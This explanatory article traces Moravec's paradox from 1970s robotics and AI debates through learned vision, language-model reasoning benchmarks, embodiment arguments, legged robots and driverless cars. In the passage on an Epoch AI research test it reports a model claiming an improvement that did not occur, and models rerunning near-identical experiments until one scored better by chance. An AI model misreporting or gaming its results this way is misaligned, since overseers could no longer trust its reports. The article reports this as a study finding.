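# Moravec's paradox: reasoning, perception and motor skill in machines, from the 1970s to 2026

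## How Moravec, Minsky and Brooks came to the observation, 1970s to 1991

Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning was easy to give to computers, while perception and movement were hard. Formal reasoning means working with symbols under fully stated rules, as in chess, algebra or logic. The observation is called a paradox because people find algebra hard and crossing a room easy. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to similar views through work on their own robots.

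The name "Moravec's paradox" covers three separate claims. The order claim is that machines reach human level at reasoning before they reach it at perception and motor skill. The computation claim is that reasoning needs few computer operations, while perception and movement need very many. The evolutionary explanation is that older skills are harder to reproduce because natural selection has had longer to refine them. Moravec held all three and tended not to separate them, but one can be true without the others. For instance, machines might have reached human level at reasoning first because people could write down its rules, even if reasoning needed as much computation as sight.

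### Programs that reasoned, robots that barely moved

The claim about the order in which machines gained abilities began as a report of which programs worked. By 1965, as Moravec recounts in *The Universal Robot* (1991), researchers had programs that could find proofs in geometry and logic, work through calculus exercises and play checkers competently. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky describes STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1965 to solve high-school algebra word problems. STUDENT was built on the assumption that "is" usually means "equals", and it handled "Bill's father's uncle" only by matching the phrase to "Bill's father". With a couple of hundred such tricks, it got some of the answers right.

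Around the same time, researchers began attaching cameras and mechanical arms to their computers, hoping to give the reasoning programs a richer world to work on. Moravec (1984) explains in *Robots That Rove* that a good camera picture reaches the computer as about a million numbers, each giving the shade or colour of one point, and that picking out a teacup or a screwdriver from them is a formidable problem. The first programs dealt only with bright cubical blocks on a dark tabletop, and ran on more powerful computers than the chess and calculus programs had. Even then, a robot could find and grab a block only "sometimes, with luck". The best of these systems took hours over a few blocks, and many runs failed completely.

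Mobile robots did no better. Shakey, which the research institute SRI built around 1970, needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a scene of clean walls and a few large, smooth solids. Moravec's machine, the Stanford Cart, was a vehicle with a television camera that a mainframe computer drove by remote control. Its hardest task was to reach a spot about 20 metres away through obstacles. The Cart moved one metre at a time, and the computer processed images for about 15 minutes before each move, so the trip took five hours, which was as long as the batteries lasted. Brooks (1991) adds in *Intelligence Without Reason* that shadows moved with the sun during such long runs, and the Cart's estimate of its own position failed. By 1984 a successor, Neptune, could cross a room in under an hour.

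Brooks compared the robots Shakey, the Cart and Hilare, which was built in Toulouse. He found that perception and building an internal model of the room took much of the processing time, while planning and acting took relatively little. All three robots relied on computers too big for them to carry, so their builders could use the most powerful machines they had. Brooks's comparison is better evidence for the claim about computation than comparing a chess program with a robot, because it measures perception against planning inside one machine on one task. However, the planning was often just finding a path through a model that already contained the obstacles.

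### Why a computer could add but not cross a room

Moravec had already given his explanation in the 1984 essay, four years before the book. He began with an apparent contradiction. Computers did arithmetic millions of times faster than people, and expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules in a narrow field, ran at roughly human speed. Yet the same sort of computer took five hours to drive the Cart across a room.

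In an appendix to his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), Moravec noted that octopuses and squid evolved good eyes and large brains independently of vertebrates, while most of their shellfish relatives, which hardly move, stayed dull and nearly blind. He concluded that moving through a varied world pushes animals towards intelligence. He used this to argue for building roving robots, and by 1984 he was also using evolution to explain why such robots lagged so far behind the programs that reasoned.

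Moravec reckoned that sensory and muscle control had been evolving for a billion years and common-sense reasoning for perhaps a million, while high-level thinking was "little more than a parlor trick" that human cultures had developed over a few thousand. In his explanation, long selection has organised large parts of the brain efficiently for seeing and moving. A computer needs to perform as many operations as those parts do to match them, and the computers of 1984 were far too small. The brain is inefficient at abstract thought, so a small computer can keep up. Arithmetic is the extreme case. Moravec calculated that one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding circuit, could sum a thousand numbers a second, far faster than any person can.

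In Moravec's account, evolution makes a skill hard to reproduce by making the brain's version efficient, so a computer needs a lot of processing power to match it. Shorter versions of the argument say only that old skills are hard, and omit the claim about efficiency, which is the step most open to doubt. Moravec's main evidence that people reason inefficiently was that cheap machines could match them, which is the fact he wanted to explain. Brooks agreed with his conclusion but did not share his confidence in evolution's designs. He warned in 1991 that evolution had patched animals together from systems that already worked, and that its solutions for much of intelligence may be "terribly suboptimal". If he was right, an engineer might find a way for machines to see that takes far less computation than the brain's.

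In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec wrote that average computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow reasoning such as chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and the control of movement. In 1989, for example, a computer calculated π to more than a billion decimal places, whereas William Shanks, whose 1873 result was the longest by unaided hand, spent several years on 707 digits and got every one after the 527th wrong. Moravec's three comparisons are not on a single scale, because the arithmetic figure compares speeds, the chess figure compares quality of play, and the perception figure seems to rest on an estimate of how much computing the brain does.

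### From the retina to the whole brain

That estimate starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Anatomists understand the retina unusually well, and programmers had written robot vision programs that do a comparable job, so Moravec could use it to convert between nerve tissue and computing power. He measured computing power in MIPS, million instructions per second. Moravec (1998) gives the clearest version of the estimate in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*.

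The human retina sends its output down about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Moravec counted that as a million detections, repeated about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Hence:

1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has by his figures about 100,000 times the volume of the retina:

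1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children*, his estimate was a tenth of that. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the 1988 book scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and that he later scaled by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He used the totals to predict when human-level robots would arrive.

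Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain is much less reliable than his figure for the retina itself. The 1998 chapter gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by that ratio of 1,000 would lower the answer to 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of the result from scaling by volume, and both methods are plausible. The volume ratio is also imprecise, because Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which shows only that the brain is more than 30,000 times as large.

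Both methods also assume that the rest of the brain computes as densely and efficiently as the retina, which is hard to reconcile with Moravec's view that the parts used for reasoning are poorly organised. His total allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, since one can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time. The figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

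Only the first step of Moravec's calculation holds up. Edge and motion detection at the resolution and speed of a human eye took about 1,000 MIPS with the programs of the time, and by Moravec's account robotics researchers had about 1 MIPS until around 1990. That thousandfold shortage at the first stage of vision explains much of the Cart's poor performance. But the calculation doesn't measure reasoning, so it supports only the half of the computation claim that concerns perception.

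### McCarthy's objection

Moravec had first argued for the importance of computing power as a student at Stanford. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems and blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress. He compared the problem to flight, which is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough engine power, though even a shingle will fly if the engine is powerful enough.

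Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, was one of the founders of artificial intelligence and thought that the missing ingredient was ideas. Moravec later recalled him joking that the necessary breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Within three weeks, McCarthy (1976) rejected Moravec's conclusion in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*. He thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision, but that with the ideas then current, even a billion times more power might not be enough.

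McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own estimates, by which a PDP-10, the mainframe that both men used, should be able to process one picture of a thousand by a thousand points completely in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If machine vision lacked only speed, somebody should have been able to show a program that worked correctly but slowly. McCarthy flatly denied Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most problems in the field were already known.

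This is a strong reply to the idea that faster computers would have been enough. The retina calculation estimates the computing power needed to run a finished vision program, but doesn't show how to write one. Moravec did have part of an answer. He argued that more power would let researchers try competing schemes that were impractical on their existing machines, and learn from the results. When each picture took two days to process, they could try only a few. McCarthy accepted that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include the million-fold increase in power, so the dispute was partly about which shortage to tackle first.

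### Minsky on what people do not notice

Minsky had met the same difficulty in the late 1960s, when he and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert wanted a robot with a mechanical hand and a television camera to build towers from children's blocks. Minsky (1986) describes the work in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. The group wrote programs to find the edges of blocks and to recognise the hand itself, then more programs to check by touch when the camera proved unreliable, then others to steer the hand around obstacles, to plan, and to verify after every step that the plan had worked. They ended up with hundreds of programs. Minsky concluded that many everyday problems are much more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults consider hard.

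Minsky wrote that "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." This is separate from the three claims attached to Moravec's name. It explains why people were surprised that perception was hard for machines, since people judge difficulty by how much effort they feel, and seeing a block feels effortless. It also suggests an alternative to the evolutionary explanation. Programmers at the time worked by writing out steps, so they could program only the steps they knew about. On this view, reasoning came first because people can partly observe themselves doing it, and vision might become much easier for a machine that did not need anyone to spell out the steps.

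One of Minsky's examples has little to do with perception or motor skill. A robot building a tower must not take a block out of the tower to reuse it higher up. This is obvious to a person but turned out to be hard to program in general. It requires open-ended reasoning, in which the relevant facts, the rules or the test of success are not given in advance. In 1991 Moravec also counted common sense among machines' weaknesses. He noted that a medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. These researchers therefore considered some kinds of reasoning hard for machines, as well as perception and motor skill, and the order claim fits even the evidence of the time only if "reasoning" means formal reasoning.

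### Brooks's timeline and his small robots

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued from how long each stage of evolution took. He dated single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish to 550 million, mammals to 250 million and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. He dated writing to less than 5,000 years ago and expert knowledge to the last few hundred years. Since nearly all of that time went into evolving creatures that sense and react, he reasoned that this must be the hard part, and that language and reason must be "rather simple" once it is in place.

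Brooks saw that the same dates could be read another way. Progress may have been quick after symbols appeared because symbols were the great invention, in which case researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He answered that mobile robots based on symbols performed worse than his own. That argument rests on the robots of about 1990, and the evolutionary dates add little to it. Another weakness of the dates, which McCarthy had touched on in his 1976 comments, is that most of the time seems to have passed when there were only very simple organisms. On Brooks's dates, about three billion of the 3.5 billion years had passed before fish appeared. If most of that time passed before anything had eyes or legs, its length does not measure how difficult seeing or walking is.

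Brooks's criticism of his colleagues, that they did a large part of each problem for their programs, has held up better. In a standard exercise of the time, a program works out how a monkey can reach some bananas. The researcher describes the scene to it in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what, and so has already decided which facts matter. If the task were to tell whether the bananas are rotten, the program would need a quite different description. Brooks mocked the assumption that the "vision guys in the white hats down the corridor" would one day produce such descriptions automatically. In a 1948 paper that Brooks cites, Alan Turing openly favoured games and codebreaking as first subjects because they "require little contact with the outside world". The early reasoning programs did succeed, but on problems that people had chosen or simplified so that the programs did not have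 to perceive the world.

Brooks's own robots do not fit the computation claim well. Tom and Jerry were toy cars that avoided obstacles, wandered about and followed moving objects, all under the control of a single chip with 256 logic gates. Squirt, a 50-gram robot that hid in dark corners and crept out towards noises after they had stopped, ran on 1,300 bytes of code. Herbert roamed the offices at MIT and took empty soda cans from desks. Four of its processors each executed about 30 instructions for every point of a 256-by-32 depth image, once a second. Their total was about 1 MIPS, a thousandth of what Moravec thought necessary for a retina.

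A laser measured distances directly, so Herbert never had to work out depth from ordinary pictures, and it was looking for only one kind of object. These conditions made the task easier, but Brooks still showed that some sensorimotor skills (sensing the surroundings and moving or handling things accordingly) took little computation. The number of operations perception needs depends on how much a machine has to perceive. Moravec's figure was for matching the human eye, which Brooks did not try to do.

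### What Newell called a myth

Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, wrote in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983) that researchers split between 1955 and 1965 into a camp that wrote problem-solving programs and a camp that built machines to recognise patterns such as letters and speech. The problem solvers thought recognition intellectually shallow. In response, Newell wrote, "a myth grew up" that the higher reasoning functions were relatively easy to automate and that the functions people share with other animals, such as recognition, were very difficult. Those who believed it could regard recognition as the foundation of intelligence and problem solving as an add-on. Some accounts of the paradox list Newell as an early critic who dismissed the idea as a "myth", but he used the word in a history of the field.

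"Myth" is a loaded word, and Newell, who had written some of the first problem-solving programs, admitted to being a partisan. But he does not argue in that passage that the belief is false. The chapter is more useful as evidence that the core of Moravec's paradox was circulating by about 1965, before Shakey or the Cart had crossed a room. It was then one side's position in a dispute over what the field should study.

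According to Newell, laboratories at MIT, Stanford and SRI took up robotics in earnest in the late 1960s. The subject then left artificial intelligence for most of the 1970s, so most of the field was working on other problems while robots fell so far behind. Robotics returned around 1980, largely because of industrial robots and American worries about competition from Japan and West Germany.

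## Learned vision and language models as a test, 2012 to 2026

Object recognition was still one of the hard problems for machines when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the 2012 ImageNet contest. Programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories. The Toronto entry, a neural network now known as AlexNet, failed on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

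The earlier programs relied on features that people had designed. A programmer might describe a picture by the directions of the edges in each small patch, and write code to measure them. The program learned only to match these descriptions to names. AlexNet learned the features as well. It consists of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes on the positive results. Its 60 million weights began as random numbers. Using 1.2 million labelled photographs, the training program calculated how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusted the weights to reduce it. After about 90 passes through the photographs, the first layer contained detectors for edges and patches of colour, much like those people had written by hand. Later layers combined these into patterns that nobody had specified.

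By 2015 a network from Microsoft had cut the error on ImageNet to 3.57%. Andrej Karpathy, then a student at Stanford, practised on the categories, labelled 1,500 of the test photographs and got about 5% wrong. The comparison slightly favours the machine, because ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a person with good eyesight can still confuse two terriers. Even so, naming objects in photographs could no longer serve as the standard example of a task that a child finds easy and a computer cannot do.

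This result fits Minsky's account of the difficulty better than the evolutionary explanation. Vision had the same long evolutionary history in 2012 as in 1980, but programmers no longer had to write out steps that they could not observe in themselves.

AlexNet also partly settles the argument between Moravec and McCarthy. It needs about 1.4 billion arithmetic steps to classify one photograph. A 1-MIPS computer with room for the weights could do that in under 25 minutes, not much longer than the Stanford Cart took to move one metre. McCarthy was therefore right that a slow computer could run a good vision program. But finding the weights took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ steps, which would have taken the same computer some 15,000 years. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had already trained a smaller network of this type to read handwritten digits in 1989, but, as Moravec had argued, researchers needed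 more computing power to find out which ideas worked. They also needed the labelled photographs, which neither Moravec nor McCarthy had discussed.

### How language models came to reason

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training adjusts the weights, much as it did in AlexNet, so that the model gives more probability to what the author wrote. The training text includes proofs, worked exercises and arguments, and a model that can follow an argument predicts its next line better.

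Models that relied on prediction alone performed poorly on unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes 2019 to 2024 as a period when developers improved models mainly by adding training data and computation. The foundation's first reasoning test, from 2019, used small puzzles with coloured grids that take people about 30 seconds each. Models that answer without working through the problem still did poorly on it in March 2026. In 2022 researchers found that models solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting.

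Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models to produce useful steps, on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem many times, and the checker compares each final answer with the known one or runs the model's code against tests. Training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely, without anyone having to demonstrate a solution. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this training raised its model R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

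According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the resulting models can automate work in a field if the underlying model already contains enough knowledge of the field and answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions unusually well.

### What reasoning costs in computation

Developers of the strongest models seldom publish how much computation they used. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. If a 1-MIPS computer of the kind that ran reasoning programs in the 1980s could do one such step per instruction, it would need:

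3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 10⁶ per second = 3.8 × 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 1.2 trillion years

It is fairer to compare the computation needed to run each program, because training happens once and the figure for the older programs leaves out the years that specialists spent writing their rules. Llama performs about two operations for each of its 405 billion weights to produce a piece of a word, which would take the 1-MIPS computer nine days. To write ten pieces a second, roughly the pace of a fast reader, the model needs about 8 million MIPS, or 8,000 times Moravec's estimate for the retina. AlexNet needs about 14,000 MIPS to classify ten photographs a second.

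These figures are the opposite of what the computation claim suggests. But they are not minimum requirements, because AlexNet recognizes far less of a scene than a person does, and developers have since built smaller models that reason better than Llama.

The computation claim does fit formal search over inputs that people have prepared, most clearly in chess. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out that a program far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is no longer particularly difficult to write. They conclude that people are bad at chess, much as Moravec had concluded about abstract thought in general. But a chess program receives the board as a list of pieces and squares, along with the rules and the definition of a win. Similarly, STUDENT, the early algebra program, could run on a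 tiny computer because Bobrow had already decided which phrases mattered.

A language model has to work out which facts are relevant from an ordinary description. Nobody has produced a program that does this across many subjects on anything like 1 MIPS, so on present evidence the computation claim fails for open-ended reasoning. Moravec compared all the computation needed for seeing with only the computation needed for the last part of thinking, after the relevant facts have been identified.

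### Proofs and research projects

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Every complex matrix larger than one by one maps some smaller, nonzero space of vectors into itself. For decades mathematicians had asked whether the same is true of bounded linear operators, which transform vectors as matrices do, on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space. Must every such operator map some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space? The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. The mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month, in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", that an internal Anthropic model found the argument and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

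This goes well beyond the formal reasoning of the early programs. The rules and the test of success were fixed in advance, but nobody had told the model which parts of mathematics would be relevant, and generations of specialists had not found the construction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports another success, a score of 98% for the model on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

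Models have done much worse at research in their own field. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that neither had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for how much the method slowed training and excluded improvements from outside the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had.

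Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts correctly describe the effect of doing so. A proof checker gives the same result every time it checks a proof, but a training experiment takes hours and its result varies slightly between runs, so a model has to judge which results to believe. Newer models had probably memorised the human paper but still failed to match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

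One weakness of the test is that the human method was a published success, and Epoch AI did not report how many human researchers, given the same 3,000 hours, would have found something as good. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article on the study, lists creativity and judgement among the agents' limitations. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees.

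Whether machines could reason before they could perceive depends on the kind of reasoning. Programs played good checkers decades before they could name the objects in a photograph. But perception came before open-ended reasoning. Networks matched a person on ImageNet in 2015, and models still fell short of professional researchers in late 2026.

### Tasks that people find easy

*ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's 2026 test, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, how the game behaves and what counts as winning. The designers excluded letters, numbers and familiar objects. To check that two games were different, they tested whether one program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate programs. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need.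 Human testers could solve every game, but the best models scored below 1% in March 2026.

The scores rose to the maximum within eight months, but they depend heavily on the setup. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* covers a dispute over the setup. In August, Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI objected that no benchmark measures a model apart from the software around it. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher November scores come from ARC Prize's results page, and the standard ones from two reviews by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

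| 2026 | Model | Standard or official setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models tested | below 1% | – |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The games were the same in the standard setup, so its lower score there seems to be due mainly to what it could retain between moves.

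The models scored poorly at first because they failed at open-ended reasoning, as Minsky's block-building program had when it took blocks from its own tower. The designers made the games turn-based so that the difficulty would lie in reasoning rather than perception, and the controls are a few keys and a click. The early scores are therefore not a new case of Moravec's paradox, even though people found the games easy and machines did not.

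Perception accounts for more of the errors in a test from Google. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably models do elementary things, given that AI has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and to a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. For example, models have to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

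The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. Each group is based on a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and the failure had to be surprising. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Requiring consistent success across repeated tries and variants lowered the average to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

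Kelly and colleagues chose questions because models had failed them, so the 73% describes known weak spots rather than everyday use. But tests built in other ways give similar results. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave models spatial puzzles to operate on a screen, and traced 57.1% of the best models' failures to perception, 35.5% to reasoning and 7.4% to operating the screen. The most common mistake was misjudging depth. Even on puzzles that required a model to rotate, fold or cut an object mentally, 35 of 63 failures began with misreading the picture. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which covered 24 models, perception caused 53% of failures and abstract reasoning 5%. Most of the rest were failures to infer what a picture implied. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models answered only 4.6% to 27.5% of the counting questions correctly.

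ImageNet required models only to name the main object in a picture, and these tests show how much of vision that left out. Larger models may close much of the gap. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) estimated the error that would remain if models and the detail of their visual input grew without limit. Most estimates were close to zero for both visual reasoning and perception tasks, but the remaining error rate was at least 20% in 33% of the reasoning estimates and 20% of the perception estimates. The reasoning tasks also start from pictures, so some of the remaining errors on them may be errors of perception.

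### Does reasoning need a body?

Brooks had argued that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could sense and act, and that researchers should therefore start with robots. Language models learned to do mathematics without first being able to sense and act, but the objections to his programme are much older than these models.

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, examined the suggestion that 97% of human activity needs no concepts. He granted that a surprising amount does not. Someone doing a jigsaw can look for a matching corner and try the piece to see whether it fits, because a correct piece never causes trouble later. But someone making tea for guests has to know how many people are coming and whether there are enough cups, which they can't determine from what is visible in the kitchen. Kirsh argued that concepts are also necessary for predicting what others will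 do, taking advice and applying a skill to a new object. For example, a robot that finds soda cans by a streak of red has learned nothing about coffee cups.

Brooks accepted some internal models. The retrospective *Intelligence without Representation*, named after one of his papers, quotes his protest that he had always allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". This narrows his disagreement with Kirsh but doesn't end it, because Kirsh wanted symbols that a machine could combine and reason with. GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 fits Kirsh's view. According to ARC Prize, the model wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in a shorthand it devised.

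Kirsh also offered another explanation for how quickly higher mental skills appeared in Brooks's evolutionary timeline. Language lets people store and teach knowledge, and culture passes it on much faster than genes can, so these skills might have appeared quickly even if they were not simple.

Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denied that those environments had to be physical. An operating system or a database is a real environment, he argued, and experiments there are cheap. His group at the University of Washington was building a "softbot", a software robot that worked in the Unix operating system and had to plan with incomplete information. Today's coding agents, which run commands, read the results and try again, are close descendants of the softbot. They fit his argument better than a model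 that only predicts text, because they act and observe the consequences.

Language models refute Brooks's engineering prediction that researchers would have to build sensing and acting before reasoning. Researchers obtained strong reasoning without giving the models bodies. Many current models train on images, but they did not learn mathematics by moving through the physical world.

Moravec's defenders can answer that the models learned from text written by people with bodies. That text already records that dropped cups fall, that fire burns and that removing a block from under a tower can topple it. On this view, the models inherited the results of billions of years of evolution in written form. This is a plausible account of where the knowledge came from, but it supports only the claim that somebody needed a body, which is much weaker than the claim that each reasoning machine needs one.

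Ma and Narayanan (2026) make a similar distinction in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define grounding as a consistent connection between symbols and something outside them. They argue that a digital environment that responds to an agent's actions can provide this connection, so a physical body is sufficient for grounding but not necessary. They concede that embodiment may be necessary for physical intuition, which they leave out of their definition of intelligence. Anyone who counts physical intuition as part of intelligence will not accept their conclusion.

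A University of Sydney article, *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), argues the opposite, that human intelligence comes before language, whereas in a language model there is "nothing underneath". If that means that such models can only repeat familiar text, the invariant subspace proof and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are strong evidence against it. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, make the narrower point that language alone is not enough to pass Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine must walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.

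Text helps least with the knowledge needed for a task like picking up a heavy textbook. Kirsh noted that a person doing this has to judge the book's centre of mass, where to place the fingers and how firmly to grip. People rarely write these judgements down, and most could not explain them if asked.

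## Robots that walk, drive and handle objects, 1990s to 2026

Robots learned to drive and walk long before they could clear a table. In the 1990s, as the computers available to robotics researchers went from about 1 to 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS), robots began to find their way around unfamiliar offices, and experimental vehicles crossed countries mostly unaided. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) expected that by about 2010 people would be able to program 5,000-MIPS robots for almost any simple chore. Driverless cars now carry passengers, and legged robots can hike and do backflips, but no robot does housework dependably.

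### Learning to walk in simulation

Honda's walking humanoids of the 1990s balanced using calculations that engineers had worked out beforehand. Many legged robots now learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that also improved language models' reasoning. Nearly all the trials take place in simulation.

Engineers train the robot in a physics simulation that models its dimensions, mass and motors. A neural network reads the simulated joint angles, the tilt of the body and the requested speed, and sets new target angles for the joints, typically about 50 times a second. The network's weights are random at first, so the simulated robot falls over. The training program awards points for keeping to the requested speed, deducts them for falling or wasting energy, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring movements more likely. For a backflip or a dance, the points usually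 depend on how closely the robot matches a recorded human movement.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal at once on a single graphics processor. A neural network trained in this simulation learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in 20.

A network trained in one fixed simulation tends to fail on the real robot, because real floors and motors always differ a little from the simulated ones. The training program therefore varies the friction, load, motor strength and sensor delays, and shoves the simulated robot at random. The network has to learn a way of walking that works across the whole range. If the real robot's properties lie within that range, engineers can copy the network's weights to it without further training. In 2022 an ANYmal trained in simulation completed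 an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

Walking suits this method because the robot touches little besides the ground. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, made the same point about a video of a skipping robot, according to *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025). He contrasted skipping with climbing stairs and picking up a bottle, which require people to keep correcting their movements by sight. Stairs are the weaker example, since ANYmal could already climb them.

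### Why handling objects transfers less well

Engineers can measure a robot carefully, but they can't measure every object its hands will have to move. When a finger touches a mug, the forces depend on friction, softness and the exact shapes of both surfaces, and the mug can suddenly slip. A walking robot usually stays upright if it puts a foot down a centimetre from the intended spot, but a much smaller error in a grip can make a robot drop a mug. Cloth is harder to handle than rigid objects because it can crumple in countless ways, and simulations of it are slower and less accurate.

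Handling skills learned in simulation can still transfer to a real robot if the object is known and the training is long enough. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience in randomly varied conditions. The hand succeeded in 60% of attempts on simpler scrambles, which took 15 face rotations to undo, and in 20% on the hardest ones, which took 26. The neural network only had to learn how to turn the faces, because an ordinary algorithm worked out the sequence of turns.

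The contrast between walking and handling fits poorly with the evolutionary explanation. By Moravec's dates, amphibians came ashore 370 million years ago, while primates appeared only after the dinosaurs died out 65 million years ago. If older skills were harder to reproduce, walking should have been harder for machines than skilled use of the hands, but it has been easier. A defender could reply that animals have gripped food with jaws and claws for about as long as they have walked. The two skills would then be about equally old, so age would not explain why handling has been harder.

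### Driverless cars

Driving is the clearest example of a sensorimotor skill that machines now perform in public on a large scale. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with an injury (841 fewer) and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (55 fewer) than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

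An independent comparison produced an injury figure close to Waymo's. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. Self-driving companies have to report even minor scrapes, so the researchers kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and a rate of crashes with injuries 81% below. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

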